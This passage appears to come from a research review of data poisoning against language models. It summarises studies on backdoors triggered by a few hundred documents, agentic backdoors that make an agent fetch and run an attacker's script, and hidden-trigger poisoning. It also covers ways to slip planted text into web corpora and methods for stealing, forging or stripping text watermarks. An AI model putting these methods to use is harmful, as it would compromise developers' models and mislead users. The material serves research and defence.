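Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, separated the effect of the number of poisoned documents from the effect of their share of the training data. The team, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. The main runs used about 20 tokens per parameter, a standard ratio for efficient training, so the largest model trained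 on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The team also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. For each set-up, they scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data. They ran each combination three times, which produced 72 models.

The researchers reused the gibberish attack. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then several hundred random tokens. To test a model, they compared its continuations of 300 ordinary passages with and without the trigger. They measured perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable. An increase above 50 meant the text had visibly broken down.

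The increase exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100. The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035 per cent of the smallest model's training data and 0.00016 per cent of the largest's. The backdoor also appeared at a similar point in each training run, after the model had seen a similar number of poisoned documents.

These numbers agree fairly well with those from the earlier study. Zhang and colleagues' gibberish attack failed with 100,000 tokens of poison and worked with 1 million, while Souly and colleagues' failed with about 168,000 and worked with 420,000. The two studies used different documents, so the match is only rough.

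Souly and colleagues then tested a second behaviour, in which the trigger makes the model switch from English to German. To save money, they resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from halfway through its original run. They varied the share of poisoned data between 0.1 and 5 per cent, and success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. The model needed more poisoned examples when many were in the same batch, the group of examples it processes before each update. The researchers suspect that it needs a certain number of separate updates on poisoned examples to learn the behaviour. This would rarely hinder a web publisher, because a developer would normally shuffle the publisher's pages among billions of others.

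Once the German backdoor worked nearly every time, the team continued training on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps, and the backdoor's success rate slowly fell. The rate of decline depended on how they had arranged the poison earlier, in a way they couldn't explain. Those extra steps are little more than 1 per cent of a full Pythia run, so longer clean training might remove much more of the backdoor.

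The same pattern held in fine-tuning. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chatbot from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. The attack needed nearly the same number of poisoned examples whether there were 1,000 or 100,000 clean ones. *SilentCall* (2026) reports an even clearer case from 161 fine-tuning runs on a 4-billion-parameter model, where the backdoor was a hidden call to a software tool. The model never learned the backdoor from fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up 49 per cent of the data. Success became common at about 1,000 poisoned examples.

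So 250 is not a universal threshold. Each behaviour seems to need its own number of examples, and harder behaviours probably need more.

### Agents that run an attacker's command

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a much more damaging behaviour. They tried to get an AI agent with command-line access to download a script from an attacker's server and run it. Because the attacker could change the script at any time, a single backdoor would allow many different attacks.

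The team pretrained Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, and poisoned data again made up 0.1 per cent. They then trained each model as an agent on clean data only, first with worked examples, then with DPO, and finally with reinforcement learning on command-line tasks.

The researchers compared two kinds of poisoned document. A demonstration imitates a conversation in which the assistant sees the trigger and issues the command. A declaration is ordinary prose, such as a software changelog, stating that the trigger calls for the command. They also tested two triggers. One was a string of rare characters, which the attacker must place somewhere the agent will read it. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could appear in a user's own request without further action by the attacker.

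The table gives the success rates for declarations after all the training, averaged over three runs. "Any of 32" means at least one of 32 attempts at the same request produced the command.

| Parameters | File path, any of 32 | File path, single attempt | Rare string, any of 32 | Rare string, single attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
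| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

Demonstrations did far worse. In the largest model, they reached 3.2 per cent with the file path and essentially zero with the rare string, even over 32 attempts. Hu and colleagues suggest that later chatbot training easily overwrites a habit of responding in a certain way, but does nothing to correct a false statement that the model has learned as a fact. If they are right, plain prose, which the hospital's copyist already writes, is a better way to poison a model than an imitation chat, and it is also harder to filter out.

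The backdoor was hard to notice in ordinary use, because without the trigger the poisoned models issued the command in at most 0.06 per cent of attempts and their general test scores matched those of clean models. The clean models never issued the command. Results varied widely between training runs. For the middle-sized model and the file path, the rate over 32 attempts ranged from 24 to 84 per cent.

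At 0.1 per cent, the poison came to roughly 500,000 documents, a large amount by Souly and colleagues' standards. The researchers also tried smaller amounts, using the largest model and the rare string. With 2,500 documents, the final success rate over 32 attempts was 1.4 per cent, compared with 20.0 per cent for a run with the full amount. They ran each smaller amount only once, and the run with 50,000 documents had a success rate of just 0.8 per cent. These results show that a trace of the backdoor can survive with 2,500 documents, ten times the number that reliably produced gibberish, but not how many documents a dependable attack would need. Because all the models saw the same quantity of text, the experiments can't show whether the number of poisoned documents or their share of the text matters for this behaviour.

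### A trigger that is absent from the corpus

In all of these backdoor attacks, a developer who knew the trigger could search the corpus for it. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) found a way to teach a model a secret prompt and response without including either in the training data. They intended it as a defense, so that a dataset's owner could plant such a secret and later test whether a company had trained on the data.

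As Di and colleagues did with their poison images, the owner searches for text that would push a model's parameters in nearly the same direction as the secret pair itself. Formally, the search maximises

cos(g_secret, g_poison)

where each g is the gradient, the direction of change, that the text produces in a model the owner already has. The cosine is 1 when the two directions coincide and 0 when they are unrelated.

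Bouaziz and colleagues scattered the resulting text through the training data of new models with 135 million, 360 million and 1.4 billion parameters. They counted a token of the secret response as learned if it was among the model's most likely predictions, up to the top 20. About one token in 2,500 would pass that test by chance. With less than 0.005 per cent of the tokens poisoned, the largest model matched the secret response so well that an unpoisoned model would have a probability of about 10⁻⁵⁵ of doing the same. Placing the secret directly in the data worked even better, but makes the secret easy to find.

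An adversary would struggle to use this method today. It requires the developer's tokenizer, a similar model and a lot of computation. The poison also reads as a jumble of unrelated words, and a standard quality classifier rated every piece low quality. Still, the method shows that searching a corpus for suspicious triggers can't rule out a backdoor.

### How far the results reach

The largest of these models had 13 billion parameters and saw 260 billion tokens. Apertus saw nearly 60 times as many tokens, and the leading companies' models are probably larger still. Souly and colleagues found no sign that more clean text made their attack harder, and Hu and colleagues' attack grew stronger with model size, so there is no reason to expect large models to be safe. But the claim that the same number of poisoned documents would work at that scale is an extrapolation. Hu and colleagues also say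 it is unknown what happens to earlier poison when developers finish pretraining with their best text.

The behaviours were also simple, since gibberish, a change of language and a fixed command all amount to memorised responses. Hu and colleagues note that they did not show an agent writing subtle security flaws suited to each program it edits. That behaviour would be harder to plant and to notice.

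No experiment has shown that 250 web pages can plant a lasting backdoor in a commercial chatbot. Souly and colleagues planted backdoors with 250 documents, but did not put the models they pretrained through realistic safety training. Zhang and colleagues did include that training, but the attacks that survived it used at least 1 million tokens of poisoned text.

Finally, every team placed the poison directly into the corpus. An outsider has to publish it and hope that it survives curation. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) examined whether it would, separately from its tests of planted preferences.

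### What refusals would add to planted text

These teams added poisoned data but did not remove clean text as opt-outs do, so any conclusion about the combined effect of the two is an inference. The most likely conclusion is that opt-outs help an attacker who wants to change a model's beliefs much more than one who wants to plant a backdoor.

If refusals removed 60 per cent of the clean text from Souly and colleagues' largest corpus, the share of the 250 poisoned documents would rise from 0.00016 to 0.0004 per cent. The same documents made up nearly nine times that share of the smallest model's corpus, and the attack worked about equally well there, so the refusals should make little difference. This is likely because the trigger is rare. No clean page trains the model to respond to it differently, so removing clean pages removes nothing that would counteract the poison. In Hardt and colleagues'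 formula, this is the case where ξ is close to zero and the ratio of ordinary data to planted data hardly matters. If the trigger also occurred in normal text, as a company's name in a file path might, some clean pages would counteract the poison, and refusals could help the attack more.

Repetition could also help a backdoor. If the developer replaced the lost 60 per cent by repeating the remaining documents, each would appear 2.5 times on average, and 100 poisoned documents would appear 250 times in total. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether repeating a poisoned document has as much effect as adding a new one. Bouaziz and colleagues did repeat their poisoned data, and their attack worked.

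Clean text does reduce the effect of poisoned text on a model's beliefs. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) continued training Qwen2.5 models on statements about facts the models already got right, such as the atomic number of gold, and varied the share of statements that were false. When 10 per cent were false, the models gave the false answer 5 to 9 per cent of the time. At 50 per cent they gave it 27 to 33 per cent of the time, and at 90 per cent or more, over 55 per cent.

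These shares match the example of the unusual drug, where refusals by two reference sites cut the good pages from 18 to two and raised the bad share from 10 to 50 per cent. If a model responded as Churina and colleagues' models did, its rate of wrong answers would rise roughly fourfold, even though the adversary had published nothing new. Overall quality may fall in a similar way, since *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) treats that loss as a function of the poison's share.

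The fourfold figure shouldn't be taken literally. Churina and colleagues trained their models only on repeated statements about a few dozen facts, whereas four pages about a drug would be a tiny part of a real corpus, and the model might learn neither dose. Specialised facts also shifted less than common ones in their tests. An adversary could instead bring the bad share to 50 per cent without any refusals by publishing sixteen more altered pages, which would usually be easier than getting into two reference sites. The refusals become worth the trouble mainly if the developer's filters would catch the extra copies.

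## Studies of whether planted text reaches a real corpus

Researchers who poison a corpus in a laboratory add the bad text themselves, but an outsider has to get it there through the open web. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that a large body of earlier work had assumed outsiders could do this. They found two ways for an adversary with little money and no inside knowledge to do it, one for large image collections and one for Wikipedia.

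### Pages that change after a dataset lists them

The maintainers of many image datasets publish only a list of web addresses with captions, partly because of storage costs and copyright, and users download the images later. A user may therefore receive a different image from the one the maintainer saw. Carlini and colleagues call attacks that exploit this difference split-view poisoning. The simplest method is to buy an expired domain and serve any image at the old addresses, although the captions stay the same.

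The researchers looked up every domain in ten datasets in 2022 and priced the ones that had expired. For $1,000, an adversary could have bought control of at least 0.02 to 0.79 per cent of the images, depending on the dataset. For $60, it could have controlled 0.01 per cent of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two collections used to train image models. The paper's 2023 figures are slightly lower and include datasets released after the study first appeared.

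| Dataset | Released | Images listed | On expired domains | Available for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 60,000 | 6.48% | 0.32% |
| Conceptual 12M | 2021 | 12 million | 1.19% | 0.12% |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 million | 0.71% | 0.05% |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 million | 1.51% | 0.10% |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2.3 billion | 0.29% | 0.01% |
| OBELISC | 2023 | 353 million | 0.09% | 0.01% |

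Older lists are generally more vulnerable because more of their domains have lapsed. But COYO-700M was already vulnerable on the day it came out, because its makers had spent nearly a year collecting it.

Buying domains on an old dataset's list is useful to an attacker only if people still download from the list. Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains from each dataset, logged the requests, and counted more than 800 downloads in six months that they could have poisoned. They used a robots.txt file to turn away ordinary crawlers, but expected it to have little effect on dataset downloads because the downloading tools ignore such opt-out signals. A domain's new owner can still exclude its images by serving nothing, as the researchers did.

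"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" reports a simulated attack on a private copy of LAION-400M. For each target, the researchers replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025 per cent of the collection, and then trained an image-and-text model on the result. The model gave the wrong label to six of ten chosen pictures. In a second test, a safety filter built on the model flagged nine of ten harmless pictures as indecent.

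The team also looked for signs that someone had already done this and found none. The closest match was a domain whose new owner answered every image request with an advertisement. The trade in expired domains is a large business, though. TechRadar's *Even dead websites aren't safe* cites figures from the security company Infoblox showing that buyers took over about 65,000 lapsed domains a day between January and June 2026. One group holds more than 10,000 of them and has spent an estimated $7 million or more, mainly to inherit the old sites' visitors and reputation. These figures don't show that the buyers are interested in training data, but they already own the kind of domains that split-view poisoning requires.

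The attack works because the image was harmless when the maintainer listed it, and users trust the list without checking again. A hijacked opt-out would exploit the same trust, since a developer who reads a refusal at the hospital's address assumes that whoever controls the address today also wrote the pages. Comparing the stored pages with the originals wouldn't expose a false refusal, because the pages haven't changed.

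### Edits timed to a snapshot

Carlini and colleagues' other attack, frontrunning, requires control of a page for only a few minutes. Wikipedia's editors often undo vandalism quickly, so a false edit made at a random moment will seldom be there when someone copies the page. But developers usually download Wikipedia's official snapshots instead of crawling the site. A program makes the English edition's snapshots twice a month, working through the articles in a fixed order. An adversary who can predict when the program will reach an article can edit it just beforehand. The false text then stays in the snapshot permanently, even if editors remove it from the live article within the hour.

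The researchers made no edits. They used the public edit history to reconstruct when past snapshots had copied each article, and found that they could predict most of the times to within about 30 minutes. They then measured how long editors took to undo bad edits. About 32 per cent of reversions took more than an hour. An attempt fails if the edit comes after the copy or if an editor removes it first, so the expected share of successes is the average, over all articles, of

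(1 if the edit is in time, otherwise 0) × (1 − probability of reversal before the copy)

This comes to 6.5 per cent of English Wikipedia if the edits are made at the best moment. For the other languages studied, it ranged from 0.95 to 25.3 per cent, with a median of 8.2. Smaller editions tend to be easier targets because their snapshots are shorter and more regular, and developers of models for those languages often rely more on Wikipedia.

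An adversary is unlikely to reach 6.5 per cent, because Wikipedia limits how fast people can edit and blocks abusive accounts. Altering a few chosen articles would be much easier. By contrast, an intruder who briefly adds a false refusal to a robots.txt file has to guess when the crawler will arrive.

### Comments on other people's pages

Wikipedia supplies only 0.067 per cent of the documents in Dolma 3, a recent open training corpus. Most of the rest come from ordinary websites, which an adversary doesn't control but can often comment on. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* examines whether such comments would reach a model. In this July 2026 paper, Graf and colleagues introduced a method called HALFLIFE, which estimates the probability that planted text ends up in a finished corpus:

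P(included) = P(injectable) × P(captured, if injectable) × P(not filtered, if captured)

A page is injectable if the adversary can place text on it. For comments, the researchers scanned 181,857 pages from a late-2025 Common Crawl release and found comment sections on 3.4 per cent. To avoid posting on real sites, they replaced the comments in stored copies with their own short questions and answers, averaging about 37 words. They then ran the text extraction and filters used for Dolma 3. This is what would happen to 100,000 crawled pages if the adversary commented wherever it could:

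| Stage | Share that passes | Pages left |
|---|---|---|
| Page has a comment section | 3.4% | 3,400 |
| Comment survives text extraction | 71.9% | 2,445 |
| Page passes rule-based filters | 28.8% | 704 |
| Page passes the English-language filter | 40.4% | 284 |
| Page passes the quality filter | 47.1% | 134 |

The three filters together let through 5.5 per cent of the pages that reach them. Multiplying the published rates for the whole chain (0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055) gives about 0.13 per cent, although the figure in the paper's introduction is 0.15 per cent.

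The wording of a comment has little effect on whether it passes the filters. Pages with their natural comments passed 7.2 per cent of the time, not much more often than pages with altered comments. When a language model rewrote comments over several rounds, with feedback on which had survived, the survival rate did not improve significantly. This is because the filters score whole pages, and a short comment barely changes a page's score.

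At these rates, about one planted comment in 25 reaches the corpus. To get 250 poisoned documents into it, the number that made Souly and colleagues' models produce gibberish, an adversary would need to post about 6,300 comments. Graf and colleagues estimate that the adversary would have to try between 100,000 and a million pages, because they include pages that turn out to have no comments.

Both numbers are weak evidence of how much risk a developer faces. In the paper's count of comment platforms, only 23 per cent of pages with comments let people post without an account. Counting only those pages would cut the 0.13 per cent to about 0.03, and the stored pages don't show whether a site blocks automated posting. A planted comment is also about 50 tokens long, while Souly and colleagues' poisoned documents averaged nearly 1,700, so 250 comments contain far less poison than 250 of those documents.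 On the other hand, 0.13 per cent is a share of crawled pages, and the filters discard most of those, so planted comments could make up a larger share of what is left.

### Adverts and rewritten text

HALFLIFE estimates a probability of roughly zero that text planted through online advertising reaches a corpus, even though anyone can pay an advertising network to place content on thousands of sites. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising slots in Common Crawl's stored pages and found no text adverts. In 93 per cent of cases, the slot was an empty box that a visitor's browser would have filled later.

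They then loaded 10,000 pages in a full browser, as some crawlers do. This time most of the ad slots filled, but usually with a frame from another site, whose contents the browser keeps separate from the page. About 6 per cent of the slots held readable text, all of it Google's automatic topic suggestions or stray code rather than anything advertisers had written.

After filtering, some developers have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose. Graf and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini to paraphrase pages poisoned in each of the four ways used by Zhang, Rando and colleagues. Random characters survived in 1.2 per cent of documents and repeated prompts in 1.0 per cent. Harmful answers survived in 70 per cent, but the trigger meant to elicit them remained in only 6.7 per cent. Claims that one brand is better than another survived in 65.3 per cent.

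Rewriting therefore works well against backdoors that depend on strange strings but poorly against false claims in plain prose. If every document were rewritten, the 0.13 per cent for comments would fall to about 0.09 per cent for a false claim and to almost nothing for gibberish. A rewriting model would be more likely to remove the hospital copyist's altered doses, which are in ordinary sentences, if it had learned the correct doses.

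### What the comments do to a model

Graf and colleagues tested whether such claims would change a model by training models of five sizes on web text in which poison made up 0.001, 0.01 or 0.1 per cent of the tokens. The poison promoted one side of a pair, such as Boeing over Airbus, and the researchers held back 20 statements per pair for testing. They measured how often a model gave a statement a higher probability than the same statement with the names swapped. Models trained without poison favoured the promoted side 51 to 57 per cent of the time. The table shows how many percentage points the poison added, before and after instruction tuning on clean conversations.

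| Parameters | Before tuning, 0.001% poison | Before tuning, 0.1% poison | After tuning, 0.001% poison | After tuning, 0.1% poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 3.0 | 18.6 | 1.8 | 7.4 |
| 150 million | 4.7 | 20.1 | 3.1 | 5.6 |
| 260 million | 6.5 | 19.6 | 4.2 | 4.9 |
| 709 million | 11.1 | 20.7 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 11.2 | 19.0 | 2.3 | 2.6 |

The smallest dose, 0.001 per cent, is probably the most relevant. If the average page has 1,000 tokens, 50-token comments on 0.13 per cent of pages make up about 0.0065 per cent of the text. Before tuning, even the smallest dose had a clear effect, and larger models were more susceptible to it.

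Instruction tuning then removed most of the effect in the larger models. With 0.1 per cent poison, the smallest model kept about 40 per cent of the shift and the two largest kept less than 15 per cent. The remaining shift in those two was at most a few points and could be partly chance. Poison written as plain prose, without "User" and "Assistant" or "Q" and "A" labels, had no measurable effect on the largest model after tuning. This makes the attack harder, because the labelled versions are easier to filter and rewriting preserved the question-and-answer format in only about a third of documents.

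Zhang, Rando and colleagues found that planted beliefs lasted through chatbot training in models with up to 7 billion parameters, also with 0.1 per cent poisoned data, so it would be rash to conclude that large models do not retain them. The two teams tuned their models on different conversations, and nobody has worked out which differences between the studies matter.

### Planted text that crawlers have already collected

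HALFLIFE predicts what would happen to text that nobody has posted, while other studies have looked for planted text already in the archives. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) searched about half of Common Crawl's October 2025 release for commands aimed at AI systems, such as an order to ignore earlier instructions. It confirmed 12,075 such commands on 9,676 of the 1.2 billion pages searched.

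Site operators had planted 81 per cent of the commands. Comments and other user posts accounted for 220, or 1.8 per cent, so the route that Graf and colleagues studied is available but rarely used for this purpose. Nearly half of the commands were in HTTP headers, which text extraction discards. The people who wrote the commands mostly wanted to disrupt or steer programs that read pages live, and a count from a raw crawl is weak evidence of what reached a corpus.

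Some opponents of AI run tools that feed generated pages to crawlers. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found eight public addresses that Reddit users had identified as serving such pages, and checked what Common Crawl had stored from each between January and June 2026. Common Crawl had archived 564 distinct documents from three of the eight. The documents came from Poison Fountain, a service that generates text and code with deliberate errors, and from two mazes of computer-generated nonsense.

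They also ran fresh output from these tools through the published filters for several corpora. These are the shares that survived, next to ordinary material:

| Material | FineWeb filters | C4 filters | DCLM filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain text | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Unfiltered Common Crawl pages | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |
| Genuine technical documentation | 0.3% | 55.3% | 0.2% |

Only 28 per cent of the unfiltered pages were in English, which explains part of their low score. Genuine documentation is a better comparison, because Poison Fountain imitates it. FineWeb's filters removed nearly all of the real documentation but kept 13 per cent of the imitation. The filters for StarCoder2, a programming model, kept 93.6 per cent of Poison Fountain's code, even though two-thirds of a hand-checked sample of it had errors. They kept 95.0 per cent of ordinary code from GitHub. Someone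 would still have to upload the poisoned code to a public repository, because StarCoder2 doesn't take its code from web pages.

Whether text passed FineWeb's filters depended more on its punctuation than on its truth. Text from one maze, which the researchers rebuilt, passed 91.9 per cent of the time when each paragraph ended with a full stop and 16.4 per cent of the time without the full stops.

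The team then searched the released FineWeb corpus for pages from Nepenthes, the larger maze. They scanned more than 443 million documents from two crawls and found one such page. This agrees with their measurements, because the crawl it came from had captured 34 of the maze's pages and the filters keep about 3 per cent of such pages, which would leave about one. This page of gibberish is the most direct evidence that planted text can get from a hostile website into a released corpus. It is harmless by itself, and the researchers trained no models on the material.

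Commercial developers don't release their corpora, so outsiders have to infer their contents from what the models produce. In *Scam2Prompt*, Chen, Saba and colleagues (2025) turned known scam websites into ordinary programming requests and gave them to four models, including GPT-4o. On average, 4.24 per cent of the resulting programs contained a malicious web address. They then gave seven newer models 1,377 requests that had led all four earlier models to produce such addresses. The rate ranged from 12.9 to 47.3 per cent, which was higher because the requests had been selected in this way.

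Chen and colleagues conclude that scam pages have contaminated training data on a large scale. They are probably right, since a model is unlikely to produce thousands of scammers' addresses by chance. But some scammers may have registered addresses that models tend to invent, and the study doesn't trace any address to a document in a corpus.

### Where an opt-out enters the chain

A refusal takes effect before all of these steps because it determines which pages a crawler collects. One of the five Reddit-listed addresses that contributed nothing to Common Crawl was blocking AI crawlers, which kept out the AI developers its owner had meant to trap. Poison Fountain answers every request with generated content, including requests for robots.txt, so a crawler that checks that file will probably find no refusal to obey.

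HALFLIFE has no separate term for this. Graf and colleagues acknowledge that robots.txt and other blocks shape which pages a crawler sees, but they took their sample from Common Crawl, where every page had already passed that test. Their 0.034 is the share of pages with comments among pages open to Common Crawl. To start from the whole web, the formula needs one more factor:

P(included) = P(permitted) × P(injectable, if permitted) × P(captured, if injectable) × P(not filtered, if captured)

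Here "permitted" means that the page's signals allow the developer to include it in the corpus. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) reports that 9.5 per cent of the websites it examined disallow CCBot. If the same share of pages did so, the new factor would be 0.905 and the chance of inclusion would fall from 0.13 to 0.12 per cent, so refusals at that rate would do little to protect a corpus against planted comments.

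They matter more for the balance between planted and good text. Let s be the share of pages that signals permit and f the share that then survives extraction and filtering. The odds of bad to good text become

odds after = odds before × (s_bad / s_good) × (f_bad / f_good)

Suppose the filters keep good pages four times as often as bad ones. On their own, they would cut the odds of a kept page being bad to a quarter of what they were. If 60 per cent of good pages and 10 per cent of bad ones refuse, as in the earlier 100-page example, the refusals multiply those odds by 2.25, so together the filters and refusals cut them only to 0.56 of the original. If the filters can't tell good pages from bad, as with Poison Fountain's code, nothing offsets the effect of the refusals.

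No study appears to have estimated the signal factor for planted text. To do so, a researcher would need a list of sites that doesn't come from Common Crawl, such as the Slovak registry's, and would need to check whether sites that accept comments refuse crawlers more or less often than other sites. The factor would also differ between developers, because many sites refuse some crawlers but not others. Lawenda found that of the sites that refuse AI crawlers by name, only 18 per cent in Hungary and 53 per cent in Poland also block CCBot.

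## Experiments on forged and missing AI-content marks

Poison Fountain, the crawler mazes and many ordinary spammers generate their pages automatically. A developer who uses AI-content marks to filter out such text risks discarding human text that carries a mark and keeping AI text that has none. The harm from each mistake depends partly on how much AI text damages a model.

### Model collapse

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known warning about that damage. The researchers fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia text, trained the next model on text the first one generated, and repeated the process. The models gradually lost the rarer features of the original text, a decline known as model collapse. By the ninth generation, a prompt about church architecture led to a list of jackrabbits with tails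 of different colours. The decline was much milder when every generation's training data included a tenth of the original text.

In practice, developers keep their human-written text when a new model comes out. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) tested how this affects later models in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* They trained language models with 9 million to 125 million parameters on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, and had each model write a dataset as large as the original. When they replaced the old stories with the new ones, error rose with each generation of models, but when they added the new stories to all the earlier ones, error stayed level or fell. The larger volume of data doesn't explain this, because models trained on an equally large but wholly synthetic dataset still got worse, though more slowly.

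They also proved a result for a simpler case, a chain of linear regressions. If each generation's data replaces the last, the error grows in proportion to the number of generations. If the data accumulates, each new batch is a smaller share of the total, and generation i adds only 1/i² as much error as the first. After n generations the error is at most proportional to

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²

which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. With a growing but wholly synthetic dataset, the terms are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and their sum rises slowly without limit.

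This is good evidence that collapse is avoidable, but it doesn't show that AI text is harmless. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote TinyStories, so even the "original" text in the language experiment was machine-made. In a test with photographs of faces, adding data slowed but didn't stop the rise in error, and the generated faces lost details such as glasses. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) cites later work in which a model trained on too much accumulated synthetic data did worse than one trained only on real data.

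Keeping human text therefore matters more to a curator than removing every piece of AI text. An exclusion attack does the most harm here because it moves a corpus from having AI text added to human text towards having AI text replace human text. Filtering out AI text is still worthwhile, because a model trained on another model's output can pick up that other model's errors.

### Signed metadata

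The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) publishes the standard behind Content Credentials. To create a credential, software computes a digest of a file, a short code that changes if the file changes. It adds statements about the file's origin and signs the whole record with a private key. A checker recomputes the digest and looks up the certificate that links the key to a company or device. If everything matches, the holder of that key made those statements about that exact file.

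The statements may still be false. OpenAI warns users that a valid signal doesn't confirm that content is accurate, unedited or in the right context. Camera makers and news organisations use the same standard to certify real photographs, so a curator could use credentials both to reject AI images and to favour authentic ones.

The records are easy to lose. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) lists uploads, downloads, resizing, screenshots and format changes among the causes. OpenAI therefore started adding SynthID, Google DeepMind's invisible watermark, to its images in May 2026 and to its audio in July.

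Human work can also carry an AI company's genuine signature. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, a credential from its Claude models shows only that Claude processed the file, and people often use Claude just to convert files. A curator who dropped every file with such a credential could lose pictures that a photographer took and only used Claude to convert.

On 27 August 2025, Nikon released firmware that let its Z6III camera sign photographs, and within days a user named Adam Horshack got it to sign a photo taken by another camera. According to heise online's *Nikon struggles with security problems in photo authentication*, he copied the other camera's raw file onto the Z6III's memory card and used the multiple-exposure mode to combine it with a black image, and the Z6III signed the result as its own photograph. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s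 C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) reports that he later did the same with an AI-generated picture of a pug flying a plane, which passed validation.

The camera signed an image without checking its origin, so Horshack didn't have to break the cryptography. Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed* reports that Nikon suspended the service and announced that it would revoke every certificate issued so far. Revocation removes proof of origin from honest photographers' pictures as well as from the fakes. It also works only if checking sites look for revoked certificates, and heise online's *Photo news* found that other checking sites went on accepting the false images.

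A provenance record can also hold an opt-out. C2PA's early specifications defined a training-and-data-mining assertion, which the Creator Assertions Working Group now maintains. It has separate entries for data mining, AI training, generative AI training and inference, and the signer marks each one as allowed, not allowed or constrained. Unlike a line in robots.txt, this opt-out travels with the file, and nobody can alter it without breaking the signature. But anyone can strip the whole record or sign a copy with different terms. Photographers who sign their work are also probably more likely than others to refuse training, so a developer who obeys the assertion could lose much of its best-documented human material.

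### How a text watermark works, and how to forge one

Ordinary text has no place for metadata, as the law firm Freshfields notes, so AI companies have to put the mark in the choice of words. The most widely studied designs favour part of the vocabulary before each word, as described earlier, and usually choose that part from the preceding tokens as well as the secret key. If the favoured share is γ and a text of L tokens contains g favoured ones, the detector calculates

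z = (g − γL) / √(Lγ(1 − γ))

The z-score is the number of standard deviations by which the count of favoured tokens exceeds what chance would produce. Suppose γ, the share of tokens that are favoured, is a quarter and the text has 450 tokens. Chance would give about 113 favoured tokens, and a detector that flags one ordinary text in 1,000 would need about 141, or 31 per cent of the text. A forger without the key can therefore succeed by guessing the favoured tokens somewhat better than chance.

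Jovanović, Staab and Vechev (2024), in *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models*, showed how to make those guesses for less than $50. They sent 30,000 ordinary prompts to a watermarked model and recorded which tokens tended to follow which short sequences. Tokens that appeared much more often than in an unmarked model's output were probably favoured by the watermark. They then generated new text with their own model, giving those tokens extra weight. On average, more than 80 per cent of the forgeries both passed as watermarked, with the detector set to one false positive in 1,000, and were judged well written by GPT-4. About 10,000 prompts would have worked nearly as well.

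An exclusion attack requires putting a false mark on existing text. Jovanović and colleagues tested this too, using a paraphrasing model to reword unmarked text with the stolen pattern, and succeeded at least 74 per cent of the time. A forger could use this method to make a reworded copy of the hospital's dosing advice look like AI output, but not the original.

The rewording also limits the damage such a copy could do through deduplication. If a paraphrase changes a quarter of the words at random, only 0.75⁵, or 24 per cent, of the original's five-word runs survive, and J falls to about 0.13. The MinHash settings in the earlier example would almost never match the two pages, so a developer who extends AI marks to near-duplicates would still keep the original. Putting a false caption on an exact copy would take less effort and be more dangerous.

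Stolen patterns also help attackers remove watermarks, because the paraphraser can avoid the favoured tokens. For long texts, the success rate of a popular paraphraser against the strongest scheme tested rose from almost zero to more than 80 per cent. Earlier research had already found that ordinary paraphrasing removes most watermarks reasonably well from texts under about 400 tokens.

Another way to forge a watermark is to train a model on watermarked text until it reproduces the pattern. In *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (2023), a model trained on another model's watermarked answers wrote harmful text in which the watermark was detected with a median p-value of 0.002, meaning that unmarked text would show a signal at least that strong about once in 500 times. A company that trains on a competitor's output might copy the competitor's watermark by accident.

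Forgeries can leave traces, because the forger knows the watermark's rules best for common word sequences, and the tokens it favours cluster there. *Discovering Spoofing Attempts on Language Model Watermarks* (2024) looks for these traces with statistical tests. In one group of tests, the method caught between 3 and 97 per cent of forgeries, depending on the set-up, with false alarms at 8 per cent or less. In *Beyond A Fixed Seal*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) developed a more flexible attack that changes its strategy from token to token.

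### Watermarks now in service

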